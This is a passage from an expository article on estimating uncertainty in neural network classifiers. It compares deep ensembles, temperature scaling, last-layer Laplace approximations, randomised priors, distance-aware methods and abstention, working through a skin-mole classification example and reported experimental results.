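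Suppose the true value at some input is 1, the noise has a variance of 0.01, and five networks predict 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. The predictions have a variance of 0.0002 but a squared bias of 0.36. If the networks also learn to predict the noise variance, their estimate of it will be about 0.37 instead of 0.01, because training treats the shared error as noise.

Jiménez and colleagues tested an ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise. All the networks smoothed over the oscillations. Because they agreed, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low, while its noise estimate was far too high. The high noise estimate would at least warn a user that predictions in that region are poor. But the networks can learn to estimate high noise only from training examples that contradict their predictions, and a region without training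 data has no such examples.

Ensembles can miss much of the variance as well. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets from the true curve, which is possible only when the source of the data is known, and trained ten networks on each. The table shows the average variance of the predictions.

| Training points | Fresh datasets and seeds | Ordinary ensemble | Bootstrap ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
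| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

With 100 data points, the ordinary ensemble captured about a sixth of the variance. The bootstrap ensemble did no better, which casts doubt on using the bootstrap as a standard of comparison when data are scarce. These results don't directly conflict with those of Jain and Bates, because the ensemble figures varied widely between repeats and Jain and Bates used tasks with at least 900 examples.

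Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that could be reduced. This is sensible when the estimates miss sources of error, but large starting weights can push an ensemble's disagreement above the true uncertainty. In the same comparison, two approximate Bayesian methods gave variances of 2.1 and 4.2 with 100 points, against 0.041 for the fresh datasets.

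Changing only the seed explores a narrow range of alternatives, which is part of the problem. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also vary the examples that each network learns from. One network trains on the half of each batch with the highest loss, another on the whole batch, and the rest on fractions in between. The highest-loss examples often belong to rare groups, so the networks differ in how much they adapt to those groups.

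These ensembles detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary ones did, which suggests that varying only the seed doesn't produce all the useful disagreement. The result doesn't establish that the new disagreement measures what is unknown because, as Jiménez and colleagues point out, success at detection also depends on how the unfamiliar images differ from the training data.

### Disagreement that averaging removes

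The amount of disagreement also depends on what counts as one model. Suppose half of all runs give a mole a 0.97 probability of being malignant and the other half give it 0.03. The mutual information across single runs is 0.558 nats. If a developer groups the runs into ensembles of 100, the ensemble averages differ from 0.5 by only about 0.05, and the mutual information across ensembles is about 0.004 nats, even though grouping the runs adds no information about the mole.

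In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) calls this an epistemic uncertainty collapse and tests it by grouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew, their disagreement with each other on photographs of house numbers collapsed, and it gradually became less useful for distinguishing those photographs from familiar ones.

Kirsch suggests that a large network may average many internal predictions in a similar way. In networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the hidden layers became wider, even on images of clothing, while accuracy remained stable. But disagreement became slightly better at separating clothing from digits, so its ranking of inputs stayed useful. Because its values shrank, a threshold chosen for one ensemble may be wrong for an ensemble of larger networks.

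The explanation is still a hypothesis. Kirsch connects it to neural tangent kernel theory, arguing that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function. But the formula from Lee and colleagues showed that this is true only if the untrained networks all have the same output.

### How to read disagreement and agreement

When confident runs disagree strongly, as with the two mole networks, at least one of them must be badly wrong. The disagreement is therefore a valid warning whatever its cause, and whether or not the runs resemble samples from a Bayesian posterior.

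Disagreement between runs is a weaker warning when the runs are unsure. If two runs give one of two classes probabilities of 51% and 49%, they predict different labels, but the mutual information between the label and the choice of run is only 0.0002 nats. Comparing probabilities therefore gives a better warning than comparing labels.

Strong disagreement between runs may come from a lack of examples, which the right data would fix, or from an unstable training procedure, which averaging or a better procedure would fix. The disagreement alone doesn't show which, but a developer can find out by labelling some inputs similar to those the runs disagree on, retraining with them, and checking whether the runs converge on the correct answer.

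Agreement is harder to interpret because it has many possible causes:

| Why the runs agree | Example of a shared prediction | Are they overconfident? |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples determine the answer | 97% benign | No |
| Every run has learned to hedge | 50% benign | No, but the right data would help |
| Every run has learned the same wrong rule | 97% benign | Yes |
| All runs started from one pre-trained model and kept its answer | 97% benign | Only if that answer is unreliable |
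| Predictions have drifted to the average of the training labels | 95% benign | Yes, if benign moles are less common in this region |

The second row is the least dangerous for a user, because a probability of 50% already signals doubt. A user cannot tell the first row from the third, even with more runs of the same procedure. The third row includes the BERT runs that misread passive sentences, a hundred of which agreed.

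Labeling a few examples can show whether networks that agree are overconfident, which training more networks cannot. Suppose every network assigns 97% probability to its answers on photographs of soles of feet, and a dermatologist labels ten of these photographs. If a network's true accuracy on such photographs is 97%, it will get at least nine of the ten right about 97% of the time. If its accuracy is 50%, it will do so only about 1% of the time.

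## What can be used in place of a single estimate?

A developer who finds that a network for classifying moles is overconfident about those on the soles of feet can rescale its probabilities, combine it with other networks, allow it to return no answer, or train it on more data. Temperature scaling, which takes the least computation of these, divides every logit by a single number, the temperature, chosen to give the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. Guo and colleagues found it the simplest and fastest of the corrections they tested, and often the most effective.

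### One number for every input

Temperature scaling changes the probability of class k from p_k to

p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that a higher T makes predictions less certain. They also prove that dividing the logits by T is the only linear adjustment that never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. At the best T, the average loss on the held-out examples equals the average loss we would expect if the rescaled probabilities were correct. This is true of the held-out set as a whole, but it can fail badly in any part of the set.

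In the earlier test set of 10,000 photographs, the network's 95% confidence matched its overall accuracy but not its 55% accuracy on soles. The best temperature is exactly 1, so temperature scaling changes nothing. A temperature of 14.7 would lower the network's confidence on soles to 55%, but it would also lower its confidence on the 9,900 ordinary photographs to 55%.

Temperature scaling can make overconfidence worse when the held-out set is small. If the network happens to classify every example in the set correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and scaling pushes every prediction towards 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above to prevent this.

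Some versions of temperature scaling use a second network to set a different temperature for each input. That network is also trained on labelled examples, so if none of them show soles, its training doesn't determine the temperature it sets for soles.

### Averaging several networks

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several networks from scratch, five by default, and averaging their probabilities for each new input. Each network starts from its own random weights and sees the whole training set in its own random order. The networks can also be trained on slightly altered inputs. Giving each network its own bootstrap sample of the data made the results worse.

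The number of networks matters most where their answers are random. Suppose each new mole network gives 97% to malignant or benign with equal chance when it sees a sole:

| Networks averaged | Chance that all choose the same class | Average confidence of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 50% | 74% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 62% |

The ensembles are right half the time on average, so even ten networks together are still somewhat overconfident. The gains level off sooner on familiar data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the error on ImageNet fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so going from one network to five gave 88% of the improvement.

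Ten networks need ten times as much memory as one, and ten times as much computation to train and run. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes this linear growth as the method's main computational burden. For language models, separately trained LoRA adapters reduce that burden, although they share one pre-trained model.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Larger ensembles were less certain about the letters than smaller ones, and less certain than Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one network and averages its predictions over several runs, each with different random units switched off. But the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

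### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a developer could spend the same effort on one larger network. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction by U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k², which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble,

U of the average = average U of the networks + variance across the networks

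For the two mole networks this is 0.5 = 0.058 + 0.442, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement. If disagreement specifically indicated unfamiliar inputs, it would be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones with the same average U. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The difference was at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. Networks within an ensemble did disagree more on shifted images overall, but mainly because the individual networks were also less certain on them.

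They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a squared-error score (lower is better) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

This is good evidence that ensembles have no special advantage on moderately shifted photographs. But the shifted sets contained the same classes as the training data, so the comparison doesn't cover things outside those classes, such as a carpet or a new kind of mole. With one larger network, the doctor also has no second answer to compare with its 97%. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, partly because a single network that performs as well isn't always easy to train.

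### When uncertainty stops responding to distance

Averaging also has a limitation far from the data. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the theorem about ReLU networks and distant inputs to ensembles. They prove that as one feature of an input grows without limit, the highest probability, the variance across networks, the entropy of the average and the mutual information all settle to fixed values. The proof assumes that every logit of every network still depends on every feature in the outermost region the input reaches.

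In the small network with a random weight v, runs with v = 3 and v = −3 eventually give opposite answers with near certainty, so their average approaches 50% and their mutual information approaches its maximum of 0.693 nats. But runs with v = 1 and v = −3 both approach 100% malignant, so their average does too, and their mutual information approaches zero.

The theorem therefore shows that moving further from the data eventually stops making an ensemble less certain, even if its networks agree. It doesn't show that the ensemble ends up confident far from the data. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large open regions of constant uncertainty for single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and ordinary ensembles. They conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

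### A Gaussian over the last layer

A developer can estimate the uncertainty in one network's weights instead of training more networks. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) does this for the last layer alone. The earlier layers are kept fixed, so each input x always produces the same last hidden outputs φ. The ordinary logit is μᵀφ, where μ is the vector of trained last-layer weights.

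The next step, known as a Laplace approximation, measures how sharply the training loss, including weight decay, rises when those weights move away from μ. A sharp rise means that the examples determine the weights well. The inverse of this curvature is a matrix Σ, and the method treats the weights as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit at x then has variance φᵀΣφ, and averaging the logistic function over it gives approximately σ(z), where

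z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Unlike temperature scaling, this can lower confidence where data are thin without lowering it much elsewhere. In the linear example, suppose b, the weight for ridged skin, is 1. No example constrains it, so it keeps the prior's variance, say 1. At (0,3) the logit is 3 with a variance of 9, and the correction reduces confidence from 95% to 80%. At (1,0) the variance is small because many examples determine the first weight, so confidence hardly changes.

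The correction also bounds confidence on distant inputs. Suppose that multiplying an input by δ gives a score of 2δ with a variance of δ²:

| δ | Score | Variance | Confidence of the point estimate | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 0.99995 | 0.954 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | over 0.999999 | 0.959 |
| Growing without limit | | | 1 | 0.961 |

For large δ, the score and its standard deviation grow at the same rate, so z approaches 2/√(π/8) = 3.19 and confidence approaches 0.961. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that such a limit exists for two-class ReLU networks, but the limit can be far from one half. Lowering the limit to 0.55 in this example would require a standard deviation about 16 times as large.

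A wider prior increases the variance but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior's width by balancing performance on held-out images against high uncertainty on noise images. The method therefore relies on a choice of unfamiliar images, as CEDA and ACET do. The table shows average confidence on four tasks, each with two classes that are hard to tell apart. The noise images had their pixel values multiplied by 100.

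| Task | Own images: ordinary | Own images: temperature | Own images: last-layer Gaussian | Noise: ordinary | Noise: temperature | Noise: last-layer Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 90.5% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 50.6% |
| House numbers | 99.4% | 98.2% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 95.9% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

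Temperature scaling left the networks almost certain about the noise, while the Gaussian method brought three of the four close to 50% confidence. The Gaussian method also made the networks 8 to 21 points less confident on familiar images than temperature scaling did. Since temperature scaling fits confidence to familiar data, the Gaussian method probably made the networks underconfident on those images.

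The proof covers only two-class problems, and results with more classes were uneven. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the method reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100% to 99.9% for a ten-class digit network. A Gaussian over all layers reduced the digit network's confidence to 55.6%, but made predictions much slower. The last-layer version took 23 seconds to fit on CIFAR-10 and increased the time to classify the test set from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds.

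The method also does little to reduce overconfidence in gaps in the training data. Suppose that in the model with logit wx, trained on moles at −1 and 1, w has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. At x = 3, the correction lowers confidence from almost 100% to 98%. At x = 0.3, in the middle of the gap, it lowers confidence only from 82% to 80%, although the data justify just 65%. The variance of wx is proportional to x², so it is smaller in the gap than at the training examples. The fixed earlier layers cause a similar problem. If they give a new kind of mole the same hidden outputs as a familiar one, both get the same confidence.

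### Keeping a random function in every network

Randomised prior functions, from the work of Osband and colleagues on reinforcement learning, aim to preserve disagreement where there are no examples. Each network in the ensemble is a sum,

f_m(x) = t_m(x) + s·r_m(x)

where t_m is trainable, r_m is a random function that never changes and s sets its scale. Near training examples, t_m learns to cancel r_m and fit the labels. Elsewhere, much of r_m can remain.

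In the linear example, let r_m(x) = c·x with random weights c, and let t_m start at zero. Training on the input (1,0) with target 1 moves the first weight of t_m to 1 − s·c₁, so the sum fits the example exactly. The second weight stays at zero, so the score at (0,3) is 3s·c₂. The networks therefore disagree there even though their trainable parts all started at zero.

The main weakness is that the developer must choose s without guidance from the data, as with the scale of the starting weights. A flexible trainable part may also cancel r_m where there are no examples, and the method still requires several networks. An epinet instead attaches a small auxiliary network to one shared network, and Gillis and Trappenberg list it among the alternatives that need less computation.

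Anchored ensembles instead use the penalty described earlier for linear models, which pulls each network towards its own draw from the prior. In Ulmer and Cinà's two-dimensional test, an anchored ensemble had fewer regions of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one. They suggest that the penalty keeps the networks more varied, but one artificial dataset is weak evidence for that.

### Measuring distance from the training data

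Distance-aware methods use a single network and try to detect directly where training data are thin. The spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can stretch its input, so that unfamiliar inputs are more likely to stay apart from familiar ones in the last hidden layer. It then replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, its logits ideally shrink towards zero, as in a radial basis function network, but its variance does not.

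Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the ordinary output layer. After training, it fits one bell-shaped distribution per class to the last hidden outputs of the training examples. A new input with a low density under all of them counts as unfamiliar. The photograph of the carpet might still get a 97% probability of benign, but the doctor would know from its low density to ignore that number. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with much less computation than an ensemble requires.

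Both methods depend on the hidden layer to separate inputs that need different answers. Distance from the training data is also an imperfect sign of whether the network will get an input wrong. An ordinary mole photographed in odd light may be far from every training example and still easy to classify. Conversely, the passive sentences that every run misread in the BERT experiment reused familiar words in familiar patterns, so they could lie close to the training data.

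### Declining to answer

An ensemble can also abstain when its members disagree and refer the case to a person. If five mole networks answer only when they are unanimous, and each guesses at random on photographs of soles, they will refer an average of 15 out of every 16 such photographs. They will answer the other one with 97% confidence and be right half the time.

Errors that the networks share are a bigger problem. If two runs of BiT answered ObjectNet images only when they agreed, they would answer about 75% of the time, and at least 30% of those answers would be wrong.

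A better score might improve the choice of cases, but the best score depends on the purpose of abstaining. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, split the expected loss on an input into an unavoidable, aleatoric part and the excess caused by the network's errors, called the regret. They give an example with two images:

| Image | True probabilities | Network's prediction | Unavoidable loss | Regret |
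|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cat 50%, dog 50% | Cat 50%, dog 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Second | Cat 100% | Cat 55%, dog 45% | 0 | 0.60 |

A system should reject the first image first if it abstains to minimise total loss, but the second if it abstains to avoid the network's own errors. If a developer sets limits on both, Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score is a weighted sum of the two parts, with at least as much weight on the regret as on the other part. Calculating this score exactly requires the true probabilities, so practical methods can only estimate it.

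### Do the methods keep their ranks across tasks?

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10, using the same basic network and three random seeds. About fifty people had labelled each of the 10,000 test images, and the researchers used the share of people who chose each class in place of its true probability. They could therefore calculate the regret, which is not possible with only one label per image.

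The comparison tested how well each method's uncertainty score detected unfamiliar images, chose images to label, and picked out test images with a high total cross-entropy loss or a high regret. The unfamiliar images most similar to the training data came from CIFAR-100, and the less similar ones included digits and textures. The table gives ranks out of fourteen for the methods described here and for evidential networks, which predict a distribution over class probabilities in one pass.

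| Method | Near unfamiliar images | Far unfamiliar images | Choosing labels | High total loss | High regret | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 95.9% |
| DDU | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 95.2% |
| Last-layer Gaussian | 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 94.8% |
| SNGP | 12 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 94.6% |
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 90.3% |

The ranking of the fourteen methods changes with the task. The rank correlation between finding high regret and detecting unfamiliar images was 0.18 for near images and 0.04 for far ones, and the correlation between finding high regret and choosing labels was 0.18. Noise between seeds does not fully explain these differences, since the regret rankings of two seeds had a correlation of 0.93. Finding high total loss and finding high regret gave nearly the same ranking (0.96), mainly because images with high total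 loss tended to have high regret.

The evidential network came first in the regret column but isn't necessarily the best choice, because the column measures only how well a method orders its own errors. Its regret on the images it accepted, averaged over all rates of abstention, was 0.81 nats, the highest of the fourteen methods, against 0.14 for the ensemble. It also fell from first to thirteenth at finding high regret when the loss was squared error instead of cross-entropy.

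The correlation between finding high regret and detecting unfamiliar images was higher in a test on estimating people's ages from photographs, at 0.64 for the near images and 0.47 for the far ones.

The comparison doesn't show how good a method's probabilities are where training data are thin. It measured regret only on test images from the same source as the training data, and it scored unfamiliar images only on whether a method could tell them apart from familiar ones. A method that does well on both tests could still give poor probabilities for a rare kind of mole.

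### Collecting the missing labels

Averaging the two mole networks shows the doctor that the diagnosis is open, but it can't settle it.

A label can help settle a disagreement between networks. Suppose the networks follow two equally plausible rules for a group of similar moles, one giving a 97% probability of malignancy and the other 3%. If a dermatologist finds that one mole in the group is malignant, the first rule becomes 97% plausible, and the averaged probability of malignancy for the next mole rises from 50% to 94% (0.97² + 0.03²). A second malignant case raises it to almost 97%. Benign labels would lower the probability by the same amounts.

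Paplhám and colleagues ran a larger test of the effect of adding labels. They started with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly added 1,000 randomly chosen ones, retraining each time. The mean regret fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000, while accuracy rose from 59% to 86%.

Choosing which images to label is harder. On two other datasets, Paplhám and colleagues could calculate the true regret of every unlabelled image. With one label per image, choosing the images with the highest regret gave worse results than choosing at random on six of seven image collections, but 7.5% better results on the age-estimation task. Regret measures the network's current error on one image, not how much labelling that image would improve the network elsewhere.

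Labelling rare cases such as soles also barely raises a benchmark score, because they count for so little in the average. A developer who cares about soles therefore has to collect photographs of them and test on them separately.

Networks learn rare cases slowly, so the new photographs may also need longer training or a higher weight. A network can fit a single photograph of a sole by an irrelevant detail, such as the lighting, and several varied examples make this less likely. However many labelled moles it is trained on, the network cannot give a correct answer for a photograph of a carpet unless it has another class or an option to abstain.
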